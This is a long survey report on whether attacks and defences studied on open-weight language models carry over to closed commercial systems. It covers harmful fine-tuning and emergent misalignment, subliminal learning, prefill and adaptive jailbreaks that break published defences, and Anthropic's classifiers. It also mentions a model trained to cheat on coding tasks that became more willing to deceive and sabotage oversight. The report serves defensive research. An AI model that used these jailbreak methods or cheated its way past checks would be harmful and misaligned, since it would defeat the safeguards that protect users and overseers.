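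But small models can become misaligned too. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, and about 24% and 19% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. A researcher who fine-tuned a small open model only on insecure code could have wrongly dismissed the phenomenon.

With open models, Schreiber and Goldstein could also save copies during training and see when the misalignment began. It appeared late enough that stopping early would have avoided most of the harm: on average, the last copy that showed no misalignment had already learned 93% of the coding task. OpenAI's service did not give them such copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead. At 3% of the usual rate, GPT-4o kept 97.7% of its performance on the task and showed 76.5% less misalignment. The lesson from open models, to train no more than the task requires,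 therefore also held for this closed model.

An explanation based on the training method transfers less well. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that 3.4% of its answers were misaligned when they trained only additional weights, using LoRA, but only 0.3% were when they changed all the model's weights. Costa and Vicente describe OpenAI's service as changing all the weights, yet GPT-4.1 had the largest effect of their four models. If that description is right, the pattern in Qwen2.5-32B does not hold for GPT-4.1. Drake and Eberstadt had warned that they had not tested it on other model families.

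The most detailed account of what happens inside a model came from OpenAI, which could examine its own closed model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning. Among 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. One was most active on text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions less misaligned.

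Outsiders could not check this on GPT-4o, but they could look for the same pattern in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened similar features in all four models it examined, including features for manipulation, sarcasm and role play. Drake and Eberstadt found a related direction in Qwen's internal activity. Removing it from a model trained on openly harmful advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. But steering the 32-billion-parameter model away from that direction while it trained on bad medical advice raised the share from about 19% to 28%. The general explanation seems to hold for both closed and open models, but it has not yet led to a reliable fix.

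### Repairing a misaligned model

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reverse misalignment in GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. Training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art raised its average misalignment score from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale of 0 to 1. Further training on any of four harmless datasets lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. The same methods worked to some degree on both open models.

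Tagade and colleagues also tested prevention, giving the models the harmless training before the harmful training, and the results were less consistent. On GPT-4.1, all four harmless datasets lowered the average misalignment. On Qwen, training on correct financial or medical advice first worsened the damage from later training on risky financial advice. They tested prevention on GPT-4.1 only against the harmful art dataset, so the closed model might have shown the same problem with financial advice.

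Harmless data also may not repair a model as quickly as it appears to. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Differences in scoring make all these results harder to compare. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies still use the original method, which gives rates that depend heavily on a few questions, the judge and the thresholds. They tested eight open models with 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. An open model and a closed one with the same rate may therefore misbehave in different ways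 too.

### Subliminal learning and the shared starting model

Some fine-tuning results depend on two models having started as the same model, which outsiders can rarely arrange with a closed model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the preference and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference. They called this subliminal learning, and it worked when the teacher and student had started as the same model.

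A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the preference. On the number task, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. To see how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

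δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖².

The result is never negative, so learning the teacher's numbers cannot move the student against the teacher's change. It usually moves the student partly in the same direction, even though the numbers have nothing to do with owls. If the student started with different weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's would no longer be Jδ, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

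Hadley and Gultepe (2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*) argue that the preference changes the numbers through accidental connections in the teacher's weights, which only a near-identical student shares. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly as without the noise in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama, whereas the noise should have weakened the transfer if the connections were meaningful.

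Hadley and Gultepe conclude that a shared start is necessary, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions. They ran thousands of trials on small open models and counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did. The table gives some of their results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. The last row pairs Pythia with models from another family, OLMo.

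| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without shared starting weights, but it is usually tiny in that case. The medians exclude students that did not beat the controls, so the typical effect was even smaller. In rare cases it was much larger, with a gain of up to 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order.

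Someone trying to influence a closed model with number lists from an open one would probably fail for this reason. A product built on a downloadable model is more exposed, as it is with altered images. The limit also seems to apply only to data with little meaning. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering.

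### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A company can also fine-tune an open model to estimate what others might do with it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

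They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% with little loss of ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. Cybersecurity training made little difference, and gpt-oss remained below o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field.

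The study measures what a model can do once its refusals are gone. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that rarely refuses, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the public version. The comparison therefore does not measure how hard it would be to bypass the safeguards around o3. The comparison was also uneven, because gpt-oss received extra training in dangerous subjects and o3 did not. o3 might have scored higher with the same training, but only OpenAI could test that.

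OpenAI made one closer comparison between an open and a closed model. It trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, in the same way not to refuse requests. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining but not in o4-mini's, and it expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally. In this case, the open model was a good guide to the closed model's abilities, probably in part because the same company built both.

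### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that most of these comparisons relied on. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On July 2, OpenAI also blocked new training jobs for customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will do the same for all remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Customers can keep using their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which it will do on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its schedule.

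Closing a fine-tuning service stops customers from carrying out these attacks but does not make the models more resistant. There is no reason to expect a different result if OpenAI itself trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code. The finding also matters for the training that companies do themselves. When Wang and colleagues trained a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, although it did not become broadly misaligned.

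Outside researchers are losing the ability to repeat these experiments on closed models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After that, nobody outside the company can repeat Qi and colleagues' test on it, while anyone can still fine-tune Llama 2. Even before the closure, the public could not fine-tune OpenAI's best models. In June 2026, the largest one available for fine-tuning was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. OpenAI's safeguards also limited which experiments researchers could run on it. Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen and Seed-OSS on random answers to questions about which texts the models had written, but report that the same experiment on GPT-4.1 triggered those safeguards.

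## Defences tested on open models and the filters around commercial ones

Some defences developed on open-weight models proved much weaker than their first tests suggested. The filters some companies put around their commercial models have held up better, though not against every attack.

### Circuit breakers

A safety-trained model can still write harmful answers if an attacker gets past its refusals. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that changes the model's internal representations of text so that it cannot continue a harmful answer once it has begun one.

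The training uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and proper refusals. It compares each text's representation in the original model, r, with its representation in the modified model, r′, and makes this quantity as small as possible:

a · max(0, cos(r(harmful), r′(harmful))) + b · ‖r(ordinary) − r′(ordinary)‖

The first term reaches zero when the two representations of a harmful text are at right angles. For example, if the original model represents part of a harmful answer as (3, 4), training might move it to (4, −3). The second term keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. A modified model that starts to give a harmful answer should then stop or write nonsense.

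The researchers tested the method on two open models, using requests from the HarmBench collection. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

| Attack | Original model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| The attacker writes the start of the answer | 84.9 | 3.3 |
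| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The model's general ability barely changed. The paper argues that the defence should work against any attack because it targets the harmful answer rather than the prompt that produced it. Gray Swan, where several of the researchers worked, combined circuit breakers with other methods in a model called Cygnet, whose average rate was 0.8%.

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reported that outside testers were getting past circuit breakers with jailbreaks written by hand, and suggested that the first tests might have overestimated the defence's strength. In 2025, an attack that adapted to the defence succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests.

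### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

That 100% comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked circuit breakers and 11 other published defences. They argue that most papers on defences use tests that are too easy. Some replay a fixed list of old attacks, and others run a standard attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

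Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which propose an input, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and try again. In one version, a language model wrote the attacks and learned from its scores. For each example, it had 32 sessions of five tries, and it could read the part of the defence's paper that explained the method. Another version repeatedly altered the best attacks found so far. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

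| Defence | How it works | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful answers inside the model | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore hidden instructions | 100% |
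| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore hidden instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector | Screens text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate model | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether text disrupts a secret task | Above 80% |
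| MELON | Runs an agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Ten of the twelve defences therefore failed more than 90% of the time. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence. Attacks from fixed lists succeeded far less often. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2% on the same test.

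The results for MELON are relevant to closed systems because companies often keep the details of their defences secret. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked, so secrecy helped, but not much. This is only one defence, and a company can also hide things that Nasr and colleagues let their attackers see. In the attacks on screening models, for example, the search received the model's confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking a chatbot would normally learn only that it had refused.

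Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They used different tests for different defences, so the table does not show which defence is best. People were still better attackers than the programs. In a set of scenarios that both tried, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

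Companies distribute or use at least four of the twelve defences. Google sells Model Armor, the only proprietary one, to its cloud customers. Meta offers PromptGuard in a free set of tools for protecting AI agents, the security company Protect AI publishes its own detector, and Gray Swan built circuit breakers into Cygnet. This doesn't show that the same defences protect ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that combination doesn't necessarily include the safeguards Google puts around its own products.

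The Model Armor result shows that a lesson from open defences held for one closed product, since blocking known attacks did not guarantee blocking new ones. Nasr and colleagues also say that adding more filters does not solve the problem, because their attacks got past combinations of filters too. They still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers. Three of the four screening models they tested were small, and all four were tested against prompt injections, which can look like ordinary instructions. Filtering for weapons information is easier in one respect, because the forbidden subject is much narrower.

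### Anthropic's filters in 2025

Anthropic's filters are the best documented of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate many example requests and answers from it. They trained both classifiers on these examples.

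Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten test questions. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the test showed only that very strict filters can resist attack.

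One reported attack at first looked like a complete success, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Researchers cannot find such errors by studying a model or a classifier on its own.

Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version for chemical weapons that needed less computation, and tested it on automatically generated jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter post on the same work, gives the rate with classifiers as 4.4%. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

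A determined person could still succeed despite the 4.4% figure. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude guarded by the classifiers. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Four participants got through all eight, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Their task was easier than a real attacker's because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas it could update them in a real product.

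### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new system judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the older output classifier saw only the answer. First, a probe checks all traffic. The probe is a very simple classifier that uses numbers Claude has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores.

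The researchers again paid people to look for universal jailbreaks. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
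| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (the final system) | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The fall in computing cost is the clearest improvement. The gain in security is less certain because the final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery. If that system were no better than the older classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the model under test and some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

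Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when they measured the older design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the final design. The two systems in the middle of the table had even lower refusal rates.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final system, and nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions, even at half the usual detail. But paid volunteers are not the strongest attackers. No volunteer found a single jailbreak for the system with two separate classifiers that answered every question as fully as an unprotected model. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

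### An attack that depends on the interface

A company can also block some attacks by leaving out a feature such as prefilling, which lets a user write the start of the model's answer. A language model writes by repeatedly adding a token to the text so far, so it continues from whatever opening it is given. With prefilling, an attacker can write an opening that agrees to the request, instead of using Greedy Coordinate Gradient to search for a prompt that makes the model produce one.

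In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model, for FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, 2026). Kimi's release post describes the model as open-weight. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the testers began every answer with the same short piece of text. The 99.4% is a maximum, not an average, but the model's refusals evidently gave almost no protection against this attack.

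Anyone who downloads a model can prefill its answers, but the company that runs a closed model decides whether users can do so. Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that OpenAI had "no plans to allow pre-fill". DeepSeek's official API offers the feature. Anthropic's API offered it when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude 2.1 in 2024, and their attack depended on it. The Kimi result therefore cannot be applied to a closed model without checking whether the model's interface allows prefilling.

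Withdrawing the feature may still leave other attacks possible. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) ran three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had refused every direct request.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A new jailbreak that also used the system prompt | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
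| Prefilling | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

Prefilling took the longest and worked no better than the other methods, so removing it from DeepSeek's API would have achieved very little. The invented conversations in *ContextualJailbreak* also worked on GPT-5 without prefilling.

The DeepSeek tests used the company's official API rather than a downloaded copy, so whatever filters DeepSeek had there stopped almost none of the attacks. A commercial service does not necessarily have strong safeguards, but the company can add them. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that closed models typically rely on external defences, while open-weight models depend mainly on safeguards inside the model. A developer could publish a filter along with the weights, but people who download them could leave it out.

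### The cost of breaking commercial systems

Few people now expect any safeguard to stop every attack, so testers have begun to measure how much effort an attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too resource-intensive for realistic attackers.

FAR.AI applied this idea to four closed models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its program tried many combinations of known jailbreak techniques, sending the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar attacks. FAR.AI then estimated what an attacker using the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

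| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably above $14,000 |

The gap between the closed models was more than a hundredfold. Cisco's tests and the replayed conversations had already shown large differences between companies, but Cisco tested without the filters that finished products have. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards in its test to more than a year of investment in layered defences. It also says every weakness it found involves a known type of attack that other companies already defend against.

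The $14,000 figure is a limit of the test, and the two models are not known to fail at that price. FAR.AI also left some attacks out of the test. Its estimates assume an attacker with little skill, and for some models an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. An expert might therefore break the stronger models for less, although the test does not show this.

According to Davies, the UK AI Security Institute's team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. The team has still broken every model it has tested. For the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

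Davies attributes the progress to money and work spent on safeguards such as classifiers, not to models becoming more intelligent. In the institute's competition with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. A strong open model would be a reasonable guide to the security of a closed one of similar ability if robustness came mainly with capability, but it is a poor one if robustness comes mainly from safeguards that the open model lacks.

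The institute's seven hours and the 1,736 hours that people spent on Anthropic's final system are not a fair basis for a ranking, because the testers, models and questions all differed. The institute's team consists of specialists who have built up methods over two years, whereas Anthropic's figure combines the hours of many people with different levels of skill.

### Multiplying the layers

A simple calculation shows how much filters could reduce the danger from an attack that transfers:

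chance of a harmful answer = chance that the model complies × chance that the filters miss it.

Suppose an attack developed on an open model gets a closed model to comply 70% of the time, and the company's filters miss 5% of the harmful exchanges. The user then receives a harmful answer in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% of attempts. Both rates are realistic, though they come from different companies' systems. GPT-5 complied with 70% of the replayed conversations in *ContextualJailbreak*, and Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

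Sharma and colleagues also tested each layer of their prototype separately, using a sample of the attempts people had made to break it.

| Protection | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Without classifiers, the success rate was 14%, and the two classifiers together missed 0.5 of those 14 percentage points, or 3.6%. This is close to the 5% they missed in the automated test, even though the success rate without classifiers was 86% in that test. The 14% rate was probably low because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters, since even a model with no safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time.

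The multiplication is correct only if the 5% applies to the attacks that make the model comply. Companies may instead know how often their filters miss attacks in general. Of 100 attacks, for example, 70 might make the model comply and 5 might get past the filters. If the two outcomes are unrelated, an average of 3.5 attacks will do both. If the same disguise fools the model and the filters, all 5 may succeed. If the 5 that pass the filters are too garbled for the model to follow, none will succeed.

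Filters can also miss the same exchanges. Two filters that each miss 22% of harmful exchanges will together miss about 5% (0.22 × 0.22) if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 22% if they always make the same mistakes. With a model that complies 70% of the time, attacks would succeed about 15% of the time in the second case, instead of 3.5%. Classifiers trained on the same examples are likely to share some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a probe and a classifier, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better.

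An attacker who adapts can change the 5%, because it applies only to a particular set of attacks. The same was true of the 1% for Spotlighting before Nasr and colleagues searched for new attacks. If an attacker found a disguise that the filters missed 80% of the time, and the model still complied 70% of the time, the success rate would be 56%.

Such disguises may make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two attacks of a type that had got past the older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Some attacks that get past filters may therefore produce answers too unreliable to use, but the gap between the two results suggests that an attacker could find others that reduce accuracy less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by contrast, kept nearly all its ability when jailbroken, perhaps because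 the attacks didn't have to get past strong filters.

Repeated attempts have an even larger effect. The table applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K to a 3.5% chance per attempt, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 97% |

The chance rises more slowly if the filters tend to miss the same requests each time.

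By contrast, an attacker who needs many answers is less likely to get them all. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a scientific process with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. With a universal jailbreak, the steps would not be independent, because an attack that works for one would probably work for the others. This is why Anthropic and FAR.AI both concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

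Account monitoring matters for the same reason, since it limits how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 3.5% chance of success, closing an account after ten attempts limits the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once to about 30%. An attacker who can open ten accounts gets 100 attempts and a 97% chance.

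## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all seven cases, something researchers learned on open models also held for a closed system, but what carried over varied widely. The table gives representative results from each section.

| Section | What researchers carried over | Surrogate or open model, and rate | Closed target, year of test, and rate | Parts of the system in the test | What transferred |
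|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on commercial image-recognition services, 2016 to 2022 | Altered photographs | Public classifiers: at least 94% on one left out of the search | Clarifai, 2016: 76%. Four services, 2022: 6% to 23% | The service as sold | The attack and the method |
| Optimised text suffixes, from the 2023 result to current models | Gibberish suffixes | Vicuna: 98%. Qwen3-4B: 61% | GPT-3.5, 2023: 34%. GPT-5, 2026: below 2% | The model through its API, with unknown filters | The attack, mainly on older models |
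| Jailbreaks in ordinary language replayed on commercial models | Invented conversations | gpt-oss-120B: 100%, by selection | GPT-5, 2026: 70%. Claude Opus 4.7, 2026: 17.5% | The model and any filters on its API | The attack and the method |
| Altered images shown to commercial chat models | Pictures that a model misdescribes | Six open models: 86% to 90% | GPT-5.4, 2026: 60.8%. Claude 4.7, 2026: 76.5% | The model and any filters on its API | The attack, but not for pictures meant to force obedience |
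| Backdoors planted through poisoned training data | The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share | Models up to 13 billion parameters: 250 documents were enough | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2025: above 80% with 50 to 90 examples | OpenAI's fine-tuning service, not its main training | The method, for fine-tuning only |
| Harmful fine-tuning on open models and on commercial fine-tuning services | Ten harmful training examples | Llama 2 7B: 50% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023: 88.8% | Data screening and the fine-tuned model | The method and the conclusion |
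| Defences tested on open models and the filters around commercial ones | The finding that defences fail against adaptive attacks | Eleven published defences: 71% to 100% | Google's Model Armor, 2025: above 90% | One filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro | The conclusion |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they count different things: photographs that a service mislabelled, harmful requests that a model answered, and descriptions that a judge found similar enough. The 70% on GPT-5 covers only conversations that had already worked on the surrogate. The 60.8% on GPT-5.4 falls to 17.7% under a stricter threshold. The average would also depend on which target was chosen for each case, since the rate in the suffix row is 34% for GPT-3.5 and less than 2% for GPT-5.

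The cases are more useful for testing explanations of why some findings carry over and others do not.

### Strength and similarity as predictors

Angell and colleagues tested two possible predictors of transfer between language models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt ten times, which gave about two million answers. The repetition mattered because for nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

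One predictor is the strength of a jailbreak, meaning its average score on the source model. The other is how similarly two models represent ordinary text. To measure this, Angell and colleagues gave both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded how each model represented them about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest representations. If a link runs from each instruction to each of its nearest neighbours, then

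similarity = (links found in both models) / (links found in at least one model).

Suppose there are four instructions, about tea, coffee, cats and dogs, and each is linked to its one nearest neighbour. In one model, tea and coffee are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are cats and dogs, which makes four links. The other model has the same links except that the nearest neighbour of cats is coffee. The models share three of the five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. With 10,000 instructions and 100 neighbours each, two unrelated models would have a similarity of about 0.005.

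Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly.

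For the most similar pairs of models, strength was always a good guide. For dissimilar pairs, its reliability varied widely, though it was also a good guide for some. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said similarity "loosely correlates" with transferability. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and three of them are Llama models of the same size.

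This measure also reflects only the order of the jailbreaks, not how many succeed. If only 1% of jailbreaks work on a target and they are the strongest 1% on the source, the measure is 1, even though the target resists almost all jailbreaks. Similarity alone therefore cannot predict the success rate on a commercial system.

Another objection, from a listener at the talk, was that a Llama model just before and just after refusal training would represent ordinary text in almost the same way but refuse very different requests. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but argued that finding a correlation using only harmless text made the result stronger.

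### A test that included closed models

All 20 of those models were open. In *JailBound* (November 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues replayed attacks on both open and closed models, using the open model Qwen2.5-14B as the surrogate. The table gives success rates for some of the targets. For the open models, the middle column gives the success rates of the prompts before optimisation.

| Target | Prompts before optimisation | Attacks optimised on Qwen2.5-14B |
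|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 60.6% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemma-3-9B | 15.7% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 41.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | | 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | | 20.8% |

A target's general weakness seems to matter at least as much as its relationship to the surrogate. The transferred attacks worked best on the two open models that were easiest to attack before optimisation. Results were mixed for the two smaller Qwen models, which belong to the surrogate's family. Qwen3.5-9B was among the models on which the attacks worked best, but the attacks worked no better on Qwen2.5-7B than on models from other companies, even though it is from the same generation as the surrogate.

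The closed models had the lowest rates in this group. Wu and colleagues list filters, model size and safety training as possible reasons, but their experiments did not separate the effects of these three.

Their results also show that stronger attacks do not always transfer better. They ran two searches from each prompt, one for high-scoring, stable attacks and one for sensitive attacks, whose effect changed sharply with small alterations. The stable attacks did better on the surrogate, by about two to seven percentage points, but worse on every other model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, they succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with 25.5% for the sensitive attacks. Within a fixed set of jailbreaks, the strong ones may be the best to replay, but a search that produces stronger attacks on the surrogate may produce less transferable ones. Zou and colleagues found something similar in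 2023, when success on closed models fell during the second half of their suffix search.

### Models with a common origin

The cases more consistently support common origin than a shared family name as a sign that a finding will carry over from one model to another. Images that forced one vision-language model to obey failed on unrelated models but partly worked on versions of the same model with extra training. In subliminal learning, lists of numbers passed preferences from one model to another far more strongly when both had the same starting weights.

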